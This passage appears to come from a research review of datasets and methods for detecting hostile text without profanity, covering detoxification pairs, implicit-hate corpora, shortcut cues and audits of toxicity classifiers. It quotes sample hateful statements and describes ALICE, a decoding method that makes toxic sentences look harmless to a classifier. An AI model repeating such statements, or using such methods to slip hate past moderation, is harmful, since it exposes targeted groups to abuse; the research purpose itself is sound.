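Alimova and colleagues' annotators followed the guidelines of the PAN 2025 Multilingual Text Detoxification Challenge. Dang and D'Elia (2025), whose system came first in the challenge's automatic scoring, explain in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that the task covers only explicit toxicity. A text qualifies if it has obscene or offensive words and some meaningful neutral content. Sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive aggression are outside the task. This definition excludes much intrinsic toxicity before anyone attempts a rewrite, although the share of implicit offence in the Tatar posts suggests that the annotators did not apply it strictly.

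Even within these limits, rewriting often left hostility behind. Dang and D'Elia read 150 of their system's outputs in each of 15 languages. They report that in Hebrew, where many posts were political and the definition of toxicity was unclear, models either removed legitimate criticism or left implicit hostility in place. In French and Italian, their system replaced vulgar insults with milder ones, such as the words for "idiots" and "losers". They do not report how often this happened.

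Such outputs are harmful if researchers reuse them as the neutral side of new pairs, and Dang and D'Elia did train on some of their own system's rewrites, after filtering them for similarity to the original. When both sides of a pair are equally hostile, they differ only in wording, so a steering vector averaged over many such pairs would represent profanity even more purely than one from ParaDetox.

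### The "cannot rewrite" answers

ParaDetox's workers who declined to rewrite a sentence could answer that it was meaningless, that it was not offensive, or that removing the offence would change its meaning. They could also type their own reason. The ParaDetox team has released these answers as a separate dataset, which groups them as unclear, non-toxic or toxic content. The "toxic content" group is for texts in which the insult is so deep in the message, for example through sarcasm, that removing it would drastically change the meaning. It is the only group meant to contain intrinsic toxicity.

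The release has about 12,059 samples, but this can't be the number of ParaDetox sentences that no worker could rewrite. Only 8,390 of the 21,000 sentences had no accepted rewrite, and some of those had rewrites that failed a check. Since three workers saw each sentence, the samples may be individual answers rather than distinct sentences. They may also include sentences that one worker rejected and another rewrote, or sentences from outside the 21,000.

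The size of the "toxic content" group is also unclear, because Logacheva and colleagues do not report the share for each reason. Workers could choose several reasons for one sentence, so the shares could add up to more than 100 per cent.

The paper prints eleven examples for each reason, all sentences that none of the workers could rewrite. Under "toxic content", one claims that feminists can't be good mothers or wives. It is plainly hostile without using a rude word, so it is a good intrinsic test case. Most of the others are less useful. One is a string of obscenities with no other content, another is a crude sexual greeting, and several just call somebody stupid. That kind of contempt survives the removal test, but a detector could catch it with a word list.

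Some good test cases are listed under the wrong heading. The "no toxicity" examples include a sentence telling "you people" that they completely lack morals, which is hostile without any profanity. The "unclear" examples include a clear claim that only a complete idiot would support the Republican ticket. The released data are just as mixed, with plain insults, such as a remark about a self-centred idiot, and harmless sentences, such as one from a reader who felt stupid for clicking on a link.

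### Making a test set from the rejects

Despite this noise, the rejects are easier to compare with the ParaDetox pairs than hostile texts from elsewhere are, because they come from the same three sources, have the same range of lengths and passed the same classifier. If a detector does well on the pairs and badly on the rejects, a difference in source or length is unlikely to be the reason.

A researcher could start with sentences that at least two workers rejected as toxic content and that nobody rewrote. The researcher would need to remove any sentence that also appears in the pairs, because the detector may have learned from it. Several readers would then apply the removal test and discard sentences that a word list could catch. The remaining sentences need matched controls, which are sometimes easy to write. For example, "Feminists can be good mothers and wives" differs from the hostile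 original by little more than a negation. If many controls are written this way, the test set also needs some hostile sentences without a negation and some harmless ones with one. Otherwise, a detector could pass by looking for "not" and "can't".

Every sentence in the set scored above 0.8 on one toxicity classifier, so a similar detector would probably catch most of them in such a test. Its recall would be higher than on hostile sentences that the classifier had missed. The test would be more informative for probes and steering vectors fitted on the pairs, since these may rely on different features.

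### Predicting which texts resist rewriting

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, used ParaDetox's rejects to test DetoxLLM, the rewriting system from the first section. DetoxLLM writes a non-toxic version of every input, even when it has to change the message. A separate paraphrase detector then compares the two texts and triggers a warning if their meanings differ.

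The test combined ParaDetox pairs, whose rewrites came from people, with rejected sentences, for which DetoxLLM wrote the non-toxic version. The detector had to label the human rewrites as keeping the original meaning and the machine rewrites as changing it. It was right 82.73 per cent of the time, compared with 79.33 per cent for the best general-purpose paraphrase detector. But the two groups also differed in who wrote the rewrites. ParaDetox workers usually made one or two small edits, so a detector could do well by measuring how much of the sentence had changed. Having people and DetoxLLM both rewrite the same sentences would separate the effect of the writer from the effect of lost meaning.

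Khondaker and colleagues also asked people to rate the rewrites. For detoxifiable texts, a rewrite had to be non-toxic and keep the meaning to get a top rating. For non-detoxifiable texts, raters judged only whether the output was non-toxic, rather than toxic or a generic statement. On these texts, DetoxLLM produced 55 per cent less toxic output than a model trained on ParaDetox. A model can therefore produce something harmless from such a sentence, but the output need not be a useful rewrite of it.

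Ke and colleagues, whose criteria for non-detoxifiable comments the first section described, have a language model decide whether a comment is detoxifiable before rewriting it. If it is not, the system filters the comment out. If it is, the model identifies the harmful intent and rewrites the comment. If a toxicity classifier still labels the result toxic, the model reconsiders and tries again.

They tested the system on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, and 1,000 from Jigsaw. With Llama-3.3-70B as the language model, they report detoxification success of 77.4 per cent on Xiaohongshu and 95.2 per cent on Jigsaw, counting a comment as a success if the system either rewrote it successfully or correctly set it aside as non-detoxifiable. Among the comments the system treated as detoxifiable, rewriting succeeded for 61.95 per cent on Xiaohongshu and 85.59 per cent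 on Jigsaw.

Much of the detoxification success therefore came from declining to rewrite. When Ke and colleagues added only the initial judgement to a plain rewriting system, detoxification success on Xiaohongshu rose from 47.8 to 69.4 per cent, but rewriting success rose from 47.8 to 49.3 per cent.

The paper does not report how many comments the system set aside, but the two rates imply a figure. Let d be the share that the system treated as detoxifiable, and suppose that every comment it set aside counted as correct. Then for Xiaohongshu

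0.774 = 0.6195d + (1 − d),

which makes d about 0.59. The system would have set aside about 41 per cent of the comments. Two simpler versions of the system, with the same initial judgement, give 39 and 40 per cent by the same calculation, which supports the assumption. If some of the comments set aside counted as mistakes, the share would be higher still.

The same sum gives very different shares for another language model.

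| Language model | Xiaohongshu comments set aside | Jigsaw comments set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 41% | about 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 72% | about 42% |

The Jigsaw comments were harder for Llama to detoxify, and the Xiaohongshu comments were harder for DeepSeek. Ke and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek version on ParaDetox, where the calculation implies that it set aside about 44 per cent of the sentences. Crowd workers had written accepted rewrites for the ParaDetox sentences, so the model must have either applied a much stricter standard for keeping the meaning than they did or made many mistakes.

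Human readers agreed well with the system's judgements on a sample of Xiaohongshu comments. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. The paper does not specify which of the two language models made those judgements, and people could hardly have agreed that closely with both. Detoxifiability depends so much on the judge that a model's judgements can only provide candidates for an intrinsic test set, and people still need to read those candidates.

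### Pairs written by language models

Intrinsically toxic sentences may be missing from paired sets only because crowd workers gave up on them. A language model can produce a harmless counterpart for almost any sentence. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such pairs, PARATOX, for which the language model Vicuna-13B wrote toxic and non-toxic paraphrases of sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic language, and the Implicit Hate Corpus. Many of the source sentences are hostile without profanity, so a detector fitted on these pairs can rely less on swear words than one fitted on ParaDetox. Because the same model wrote both sides of each pair, the detector also can't tell them apart by whether a human or a machine wrote them.

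Wang and colleagues say the pairs change toxicity while preserving meaning. These two aims conflict when a sentence is intrinsically toxic, no matter who rewrites it. Four invented rewrites of "People like you should not have a say in this" show what can be lost.

| Rewrite | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "It might be best if people like you left this to others." | The target and the demand | The tone |
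| "People like you should have a say in this." | The target and nearly every word | The claim is reversed |
| "Some people should not have a say in this." | The demand and most words | The target disappears |
| "There are many views on who should decide this." | The subject | The claim and the target disappear |

The polite version is still hostile, so a pair containing it would teach a detector about tone. The reversed claim is the most useful because it works as a matched control. But only the toxic sentence here contains "not", so a set of such pairs would also need to balance negations across toxic and non-toxic sentences.

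Removing the target creates a different shortcut, because only the toxic sentence in the pair then mentions a group. The successful rewrite in Ke and colleagues' Ivy League example did this by replacing "girls" with "some individuals". A bland general remark also removes the target, along with the claim and most of the original vocabulary, so the two sentences share little except their topic.

The average difference between the two sides will reflect whichever of these changes Vicuna made most often. Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs strictly, but acknowledge that the pairs depend on Vicuna's abilities and biases and may be less varied than human rewrites. A reader could sort a few hundred pairs by what changed, as in the table. Researchers could then fit one vector on the reversed claims and another on the pairs that lost their target, and check whether the two vectors point in similar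 directions.

Pairs that change the message can still be useful for steering. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) derived vectors from contrasting examples for several tasks, including making toxic sentences harmless and continuing negative sentences in a positive way. The second, a sentiment task, openly changes the message. The effect of its vector varied greatly with the examples chosen, even when the number of examples and the steering strength stayed the same. If toxicity behaves similarly, two sets of pairs that change the message in different ways could produce vectors with very different effects.

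Pairs like those in PARATOX include hostile sentences with clean wording, so if a method fitted on them does well on held-out sentences of the same kind, the result is less surprising than it would be for a method fitted on ParaDetox. Wang and colleagues split their pairs into two halves, computed the steering vectors on one half and evaluated them on the other, then swapped the halves. The test sentences therefore came from the same sources as the fitting data, and Vicuna had paraphrased both. Testing whether the method has learned hostile meaning in general would require hostile texts and matched controls from a source that wasn't used to make the pairs.

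## How datasets of toxic text without profanity are built and checked

Researchers have built several datasets of hostile text with little or no profanity, including the two that Wang and colleagues used as sources for the sentences in PARATOX. They usually call such text "implicit", but *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) distinguishes sentences that plainly assert something harmful without toxic words from sentences that state one thing while implying another. Plain assertions suit an intrinsic test set better because readers need less context to recognise the hostility. Most of the datasets mix the two kinds, so a researcher has to pick out the plain assertions.

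### The Implicit Hate Corpus

One way to find toxic text without profanity is to collect posts from hate groups and discard those with rude words. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues did this in *Latent Hatred* (2021) to build the Implicit Hate Corpus. They started from a list of American hate groups published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. They took the three Twitter accounts with the most followers from each of the eight largest ideological clusters and collected 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies from 2015 to 2017.

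The researchers kept only tweets containing words typical of each ideology. They then removed tweets that HateSonar, an existing classifier, labelled offensive, and any that contained a term from either of two lists of swear words and hateful terms. In the finished corpus, 3.2 per cent of the hateful posts contain an expletive, compared with about 70 per cent in one earlier Twitter dataset.

Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. The majority label was implicit hate for 4,909 tweets, explicit hate for 933 and not hate for 13,291. (These counts add up to 19,133, slightly more than the paper's total of 19,112.) At least two workers agreed on 95.3 per cent of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6 per cent.

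ElSherief and colleagues then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories. Crowd workers agreed less than 30 per cent of the time, so three trained research assistants did the sorting instead. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.61 in one check and 0.55 in a later one. They also decided that 756 of the 4,909 tweets (15 per cent) were not hateful.

| Category | What it covers | Tweets at first | Tweets in the final corpus |
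|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presenting the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Displaying the power of the writer's own group, or praising hate groups | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime, terrorism or other bad traits | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Inferiority | Implying that a group is lesser or less than human | 241 | 863 |
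| Irony | Attacking a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 |
| Threats | Committing to harm a group or take away its rights | 57 | 666 |
| Other | Anything else | 58 | 80 |

To enlarge the three smallest categories, ElSherief and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, used it to find likely examples among 364,300 others, and added posts from two existing datasets. The research assistants labelled all the additions. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that examples found by a classifier may be unusually easy for classifiers, and that the borrowed posts may introduce shortcuts. Most of the corpus's threats, ironic posts and claims of inferiority come from these additions.

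Some of the categories suit an intrinsic test set better than others. One of the paper's examples of a threat, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", is hostile no matter who writes it. Its example of irony is a joke that Disney will be forced to hire Americans, which many readers would find harmless if they didn't know it came from a hate group. The corpus also includes a headline fragment about the conviction of three Muslims. A detector that gives this fragment a low score hasn't necessarily missed hostile meaning.

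Later studies use different versions of the corpus. The original paper gives the full size as 22,584. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes 21,480 tweets, and *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses 18,666, of which 5,460 are hateful. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) also has 5,460 hateful tweets and excludes explicit hate. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

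### ToxiGen

A language model can also write the sentences. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic and half benign. For each group, they gathered 20 to 50 benign example sentences, starting from blogs and news articles, and a similar set of toxic examples, starting from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 a list of five random examples from one set, and it continued the list with a new, similar sentence. Each statement was labeled toxic or benign according to the set its examples came from.

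They wrote 14,174 of the statements with a second method, ALICE, which makes sentences that a particular toxicity classifier gets wrong. GPT-3 normally chooses each next word by its probability given the text so far. ALICE instead ranks each candidate word w by

0.5 log p_LM(w) + 0.5 log p_CLF(w),

where p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the word and p_CLF is the classifier's probability that the sentence, with that word added, belongs to a chosen class. After a toxic prompt, the chosen class is "benign", so ALICE favours toxic sentences that look harmless to the classifier. After a benign prompt it is "toxic", which favours harmless sentences that look toxic. The classifier was a version of HateBERT, a language model adapted for detecting abuse.

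A word-list check found no profanity or slurs in 98.2 per cent of the statements. Among the toxic statements, the share ranged from 93.9 per cent for those about Asian people to 99.8 per cent for those about people with mental disabilities.

Hartvigsen and colleagues had three annotators rate each of 792 test statements for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Statements that scored above 3 counted as toxic. All three annotators agreed on the class for 55 per cent of the statements, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46. Readers also thought that people had written 90.5 per cent of the statements.

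A larger check of 8,960 training statements showed that many of the toxic labels were wrong. Annotators judged only 57.9 per cent of the statements that GPT-3 wrote from toxic prompts without ALICE to be toxic, and 66.9 per cent of those it wrote with ALICE. They confirmed at least 90 per cent of the benign labels for both methods. Since ALICE produced only about 5 per cent of ToxiGen, annotators would reject roughly two in five of the dataset's toxic labels. Anyone taking test cases from ToxiGen should use the statements with human ratings. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings* lists 940 such statements in the current test portion, 406 of them hateful.

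### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups. Three members of the target group and three other people rated each statement. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a language model, turn each statement into two conversations, one harmful and one harmless, by adding a comment before and after it. They dropped the poor results and collected ratings for the remaining 4,302 conversations in the same way. The full dataset has 6,822 items and about 40,000 ratings. The target groups rated 40 per cent of the items as toxic.

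Schouten and colleagues used real conversations instead. Their dataset, ToxiREX, contains Reddit comments in Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Spanish and Turkish, from discussions of 15 major events between 2020 and 2023. GPT-4o labelled a training set of about 125,000 comments, and three fluent speakers of each language labelled a test set of 2,918. Annotators saw each comment below the ones it replied to.

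ToxiREX also uses a version of the removal test. If annotators think a comment might be toxic, they say whether it is "only toxic because it uses inappropriate words", such as slurs or name-calling. If the words are not the only reason, they write down what the comment implies and answer further questions about that claim, such as whether it concerns a group's nature or its behaviour. A researcher could use the answers to pick out comments with a hostile claim, then apply a word list to find those without profanity.

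*ParsHate* (2026) is a dataset of Persian posts from 2013 to 2022. It labels the target of each hateful post, the rhetorical strategy behind any implicit hate, and the words that express it. The paper criticises earlier Persian datasets for finding posts by keyword or user profile, which under-represents implicit hate. The Implicit Hate Corpus used both methods, so it may have missed profanity-free hostility from ordinary users or on subjects outside its keywords.

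### Group names and other accidental cues

A dataset without profanity can still have surface cues, and the most common is the name of the target group. In *Implicitly Abusive Language* (2021), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder found that 67.3 per cent of the posts mentioning "woman" and 93.8 per cent of those mentioning "Jew" were abusive in Social Bias Frames, a dataset of about 45,000 social media posts. A detector could therefore do well on such a dataset by flagging every mention of certain groups. ElSherief and colleagues similarly found that classifiers trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus flagged too many harmless tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black".

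A detector can learn to associate a group with abuse even after the group's name is deleted, because other words often reveal the group. If almost every post about Muslims in a dataset is abusive, the detector can learn to flag posts that mention a mosque. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding harmless texts with the same cues, so that the cues no longer predict the label.

ToxiGen balances group names by including roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each group. For women, for example, it has 10,535 toxic and 11,094 benign statements. But the toxic and benign statements can still differ in other ways, such as length. Toxic statements about women average 81 characters and benign ones 64, while toxic statements about LGBTQ+ people average 96 and benign ones 111. A test on a single group could therefore reward a detector for measuring length, even though the difference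 largely disappears across the whole dataset.

Sentiment is harder to balance between hostile and harmless statements. One of the example sentences for ToxiGen's benign statements is a remark that many influential people are of Asian descent. If the hostile statements are negative and the harmless ones are positive or neutral, a detector of negative sentiment could separate them. In *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) checked another dataset, in which annotators had written harmless sentences about the groups to reduce this kind of bias. More than 80 per cent of the harmless sentences about four groups were positive or neutral, contained a negation, or reported someone else's abuse.

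Their own dataset avoids this by using negative sentences for both the abusive and the harmless examples. They searched Twitter for the name of a group followed by a negative verb and kept simple sentences without abusive words. "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" counts as abusive, and "Women dread return of Taliban overseas" counts as harmless. They removed hashtags and user names, used about one tweet per user, and included 965 different verbs in the English data so that a few common verbs wouldn't dominate. The dataset has 2,221 English and 970 German sentences about women, Jews, Muslims and gay people, and a little over half of them are abusive.

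This is the best-controlled of these datasets, but it leaves out positive stereotypes, such as the claim that a group is naturally good with money, and hostility spread over several sentences. Many of its harmless sentences read like headlines about a single event, while the abusive ones tend to be generalisations. Wiegand and colleagues used this difference to build a classifier. In an intrinsic test set, the difference would be another shortcut, so some of the matched controls should be harmless generalisations.

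Combining sources can create further cues. Social Bias Frames includes posts from Reddit forums for abusive jokes, most of which are a question followed by a short answer. Jokes made up 41 per cent of Wiegand and colleagues' 2021 sample of its implicitly abusive posts. More than 80 per cent of all the posts in the question-and-answer format were abusive, so a detector could learn to recognise the format without understanding the jokes. The dataset also combines tweets, few of them abusive, with long posts from a white supremacist website, so the style of a post is a strong clue to whether it is abusive. Taking hostile and harmless texts from the same source prevents this.

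### What classifiers and word lists filter out

Removing posts that an existing classifier flags biases a dataset against that classifier. ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets that HateSonar labelled offensive, so the remaining hostile tweets are mostly ones that HateSonar had missed or placed in a different class. A low score for HateSonar on this corpus is therefore partly a result of how they built it, and similar classifiers will share the disadvantage. ALICE's statements are biased against HateBERT in the same way. A new detector could score higher than these classifiers on such data simply by making different mistakes.

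Some datasets are screened the opposite way, keeping only text that a classifier flags. ParaDetox, described in the previous section, and ToxiREX were both built this way. For ToxiREX, GPT-4o flagged about 10 per cent of the Reddit conversations as containing hate speech, and Schouten and colleagues used only those. They expected GPT-4o to flag too much rather than too little, but any hostility it missed is absent from the dataset. GPT-4o also labelled the training set, so a model trained on those labels may learn to miss the same kinds of hostility.

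Having people read a random sample avoids relying on a toxicity classifier, but it is slow. The Gab Hate Corpus consists of 27,665 random posts from Gab, a social network. ElSherief and colleagues report that 9.1 per cent are hateful and that 28.2 per cent of those contain expletives. That leaves about 1,800 hateful posts without expletives, or about one in 15. Searching for a sentence pattern, as in the 2022 dataset, also avoids relying on a classifier and finds such posts faster.

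The share of "implicit" abuse in a dataset also depends heavily on the word list used. In one dataset of racist and sexist posts, 17.6 per cent of the hateful tweets contain words from a list of swear words, but 44.4 per cent contain words from the larger lexicon used by Wiegand and colleagues, which includes abusive words such as "scum". ToxiGen's figure of 98.2 per cent implicit text comes from a profanity list, so it would probably be lower with the larger lexicon.

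Even the larger lexicon missed abusive words in many posts. Wiegand and colleagues read 500 abusive posts from each of five datasets, none containing a word from the lexicon, and found that 14.5 per cent contained other abusive words. In the dataset by Zampieri and colleagues, the figure was 34.4 per cent. A lexicon also misses deliberate misspellings such as "id1ot" unless someone adds them or a program converts them to normal spelling first.

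Word lists and human annotators can both miss coded terms. Of 100 hateful tweets that ElSherief and colleagues' best classifier missed, 15 contained coded symbols, such as an abbreviation for a white pride slogan or the triple brackets that antisemites put around names. ToxiGen's annotators rated a message thanking MGTOW as harmless, probably because they didn't know MGTOW is a misogynistic movement. Such terms make weak test cases, as do the coded words in the first section.

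Searching for hostile phrases also collects text that isn't hostile. Wiegand and colleagues read 50 tweets containing the claim that homosexuality is unnatural, and in 76 per cent of them the writer quoted the claim to oppose it. People have to label such tweets, but the tweets are also useful as matched controls because they share the wording of the hostile ones.

### Traces of machine writing

Readers usually mistook ToxiGen's statements for human writing, but classifiers may still detect traces of how GPT-3 generated them. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT only on statements generated with ALICE, then tested it on human-rated statements generated with and without ALICE. Its AUROC was 1.00 on the ALICE statements and 0.80 on the others. When trained on statements generated without ALICE, it scored 0.80 on the ALICE statements and 0.95 on the others.

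A perfect score is suspicious because all three annotators agreed on only about half of the test statements. ALICE made toxic sentences look harmless to HateBERT and harmless sentences look toxic, so HateBERT could have reached that score by learning to reverse its original judgements. Its AUROC on ALICE's statements was 0.44 before this training, slightly worse than guessing. ALICE's sentences were also much more predictable to GPT-2, another language model, which again suggests that the two methods produce different styles.

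As with PARATOX, a single model wrote both the toxic and the benign statements, so a detector can't separate them simply by recognising machine text. But GPT-3 may still have written the two kinds in different styles, especially because the toxic prompts started from hate forums and the benign ones from blogs and news. A safer test set would include human-written texts and report results on them separately.

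### Disagreement about indirect hostility

Annotators often disagree about hostility without rude words. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which presents another dataset, reports a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.56 for toxicity. The paper lists values from 0.46 to 0.64 for earlier datasets, with ToxiGen the highest. When Suvarna and colleagues collected new ratings for ToxiGen statements from a different mix of people, alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group. ToxiGen's earlier figure may therefore partly reflect how similar its annotators were to one another.

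Members of the target group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the items in ModelCitizens. Overall, outsiders rated statements as toxic more often, especially those about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to miss harm in statements about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues treat the target group's ratings as correct. This is reasonable for judging harm to that group, but it doesn't settle cases where its members disagree.

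Agreement falls further when annotators have to interpret a hostile message. In ToxiREX, the average kappa was 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic and 0.41 for whether the words alone made it so. Among comments that all the annotators agreed had a toxic implication, kappa was 0.24 for the kind of claim, 0.19 for sarcasm and 0.03 for whether the comment used a stereotype.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments and found that annotators had often picked different but correct implications of the same comment. After the researchers fixed errors and counted such answers as agreement, annotators agreed at least 72 per cent of the time on each main question about the implication. But the review covered only comments that everyone considered toxic, so it can't explain disagreements about whether a comment was toxic.

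A small test set can avoid most disputes by keeping only texts on which annotators strongly agree. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) did this for sentences from academic peer reviews. Three annotators first rated a small set and discussed their differences, and the two who agreed most then rated 300 more sentences. The final set has 131 toxic and 182 non-toxic sentences, all with unanimous labels. But such a set contains only the clearer cases, and choosing the two annotators who agree most makes the labels look more certain than they would with other readers.

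### A recipe for a small intrinsic test set

The following recipe combines methods from these studies, none of which used every step. It is meant to produce 100 hostile texts and 100 matched controls.

1. Take candidates from at least two sources, one of them written by people. The human-rated part of ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus and the sentences that ParaDetox workers could not rewrite are all possible. Do not use a toxicity classifier to choose among them, and remove anything that also appears in the data used to fit the detector. About 300 candidates should be enough if the yield resembles ToxiGen's, where 58 per cent of the supposedly toxic statements were toxic and annotators were unanimous on 55 per cent of the test statements.

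2. Convert unusual spellings to normal ones, delete hashtags and user names, and remove every text with a word from either a profanity list or a lexicon of abusive words. Then have someone read the rest for insults and coded terms that the lists missed.

3. Write a matched control for each remaining text, or find one in the same source. It should name the same group and have a similar length, sentiment and degree of generality. For "Immigrants come here to take what belongs to us", a suitable control is "Immigrants come here to escape what happened to them". Balance negations across the two sides. The word lists have removed all harmless profanity, so collect that as a separate set.

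4. Mix the hostile texts with the controls and show them to five annotators, including members of the target groups where possible. Ask whether each text is hostile, whether it would still be hostile with its harshest words replaced by mild ones, and whether the answer depends on who wrote it. The second question is the removal test, and the third helps to identify texts that need too much context.

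5. Before anyone starts, set the level of agreement required, such as four out of five. If all five annotators guessed at random, a simple majority would call half the texts hostile, but four or more would do so for only 19 per cent. Keep a pair only if the hostile text passes and the same number of annotators find its control harmless. Report kappa for all the candidates, including the rejected ones, because agreement on the surviving texts will be high by design.

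6. Check that a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, cannot separate the hostile texts from the controls. Train it on part of the set and test it on the rest, keeping each text and its control in the same part. With 100 texts on each side, a model that is guessing should have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58. Because a model trained on so few texts may fail for lack of data, train another on a large dataset such as ToxiGen and test that too. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, a model using only words and short phrases had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.4, compared with 70.4 for the best neural network, so word choice alone gives away much of the answer there. If either model succeeds, find the words it relies on and add controls containing them. Deleting the hostile texts that it caught would only produce another dataset selected by a classifier's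 mistakes.

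## How toxicity classifiers handle harmless swearing and clean-worded hostility

Researchers can audit a classifier without seeing inside it by sending it texts that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes. Most older audits tested the Perspective API, which often flagged friendly swearing and missed politely worded hostility. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer systems, including language models prompted to act as judges. Some of these systems miss most clean-worded hostility, while others flag almost any sentence about a minority group.

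### Friendly swearing and the Perspective API

Surge AI, which ran the album post test in the first section, also ran a larger one. Its native English-speaking labellers collected 500 harmless social media posts containing profanity and 500 toxic ones. Perspective scored 61 per cent of the harmless posts and 87 per cent of the toxic ones above 0.9, which Surge AI describes as the suggested default threshold. Deleting every post above that threshold would remove 305 harmless posts and 435 toxic ones, so about 41 per cent of the deleted posts would be harmless.

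The gap between 61 and 87 per cent shows that Perspective responded to something besides the presence of profanity. But every post in the test contained profanity, so the test can't show how much the swearing raised the scores. Comparing the same sentence with and without a swear word can show this. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) recounts an earlier experiment in which adding one swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82 on an older version of Perspective.

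Surge AI blames poor labels for such mistakes. It lists ten comments, including "Hot damn," that raters had marked as angry although most were plainly excited or friendly. The comments come from GoEmotions, Google's collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. A model trained on such labels would learn that swearing means anger. But Surge AI sells data labelling, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, and it offers no evidence about the labels that Jigsaw used.

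Piedras and colleagues found an even higher rate of false alarms with SASS, their own set of 250 short texts. Eight of its ten equal-sized categories contain hostile or manipulative remarks, one contains harmless remarks that a classifier might wrongly flag, and one contains neutral sentences. The three researchers scored the toxicity of every text themselves. Perspective rated all 18 harmless texts with swear words as toxic. GPT-3, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, rated 15 of the 18 as toxic.

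SASS probably makes Perspective look worse than a random sample would. For each category, the researchers tested 15 of the 25 texts on Perspective before including them. They kept hostile texts only if Perspective scored them below 0.5. They seem to have done the reverse for the harmless category, since one of its pre-tested examples scored 0.67. So up to 15 of the 18 sweary texts may be in the set because Perspective got them wrong. The researchers didn't use GPT-3 to select texts, so its result is fairer, but with only 18 texts its true rate could be from about 59 to 96 per cent.

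The same selection explains much of Perspective's recall of only 5 per cent. By the researchers' scores, 181 of the 250 texts are toxic, and Perspective caught about nine of them. The selection made it certain that Perspective would miss around 120 of the hostile texts. Perspective flagged only 34 texts, and about half of them contained profanity, which matches the 18 harmless ones. Most of the SASS texts it flagged were therefore friendly swearing.

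Some of the individual texts are more informative than these totals. Perspective gave a score of 0.36 to "We don't admit people from your race in this forum", which is plainly hostile but contains no rude words. Other texts make poor test cases. The researchers expected a high toxicity score for "It's weird how she's taller than her husband", but many readers would find it merely tactless.

### HateCheck's functional tests

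In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers with functional tests, a method from software engineering. Each test checks whether a program does one specific thing correctly, such as recognising a threat. They wrote 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

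Röttger and colleagues made most of the 3,728 test cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each case, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93) was far higher than for the datasets in the previous section. One reason is that the researchers left out humour and other content that people disagree about calling hateful.

They tested Perspective, the commercial system SiftNinja, and two versions of the older language model BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly on seven of the tests.

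| Test | Perspective | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with profanity | 100.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Open statements of hatred | 98.6 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation, such as saying a group belongs in a zoo | 85.0 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
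| Harmless negations, such as "No immigrant deserves to die" | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |

Perspective classified 98 per cent of the harmless profanity correctly here, although Surge AI found that it flagged 61 per cent. The two results are compatible because Surge AI used Perspective's toxicity score, whereas Röttger and colleagues used its "identity attack" score, which is meant to rise only when a comment attacks someone for who they are. The BERT models may have done well for a similar reason. Their training data labelled offensive but not hateful tweets as non-hateful, which probably gave them many examples of swearing without hate.

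SiftNinja caught only 9 per cent of all the hateful cases, and a system that flags almost nothing will pass any test made up of harmless text. Its perfect score on harmless profanity is therefore little evidence that it can tell profanity from hate.

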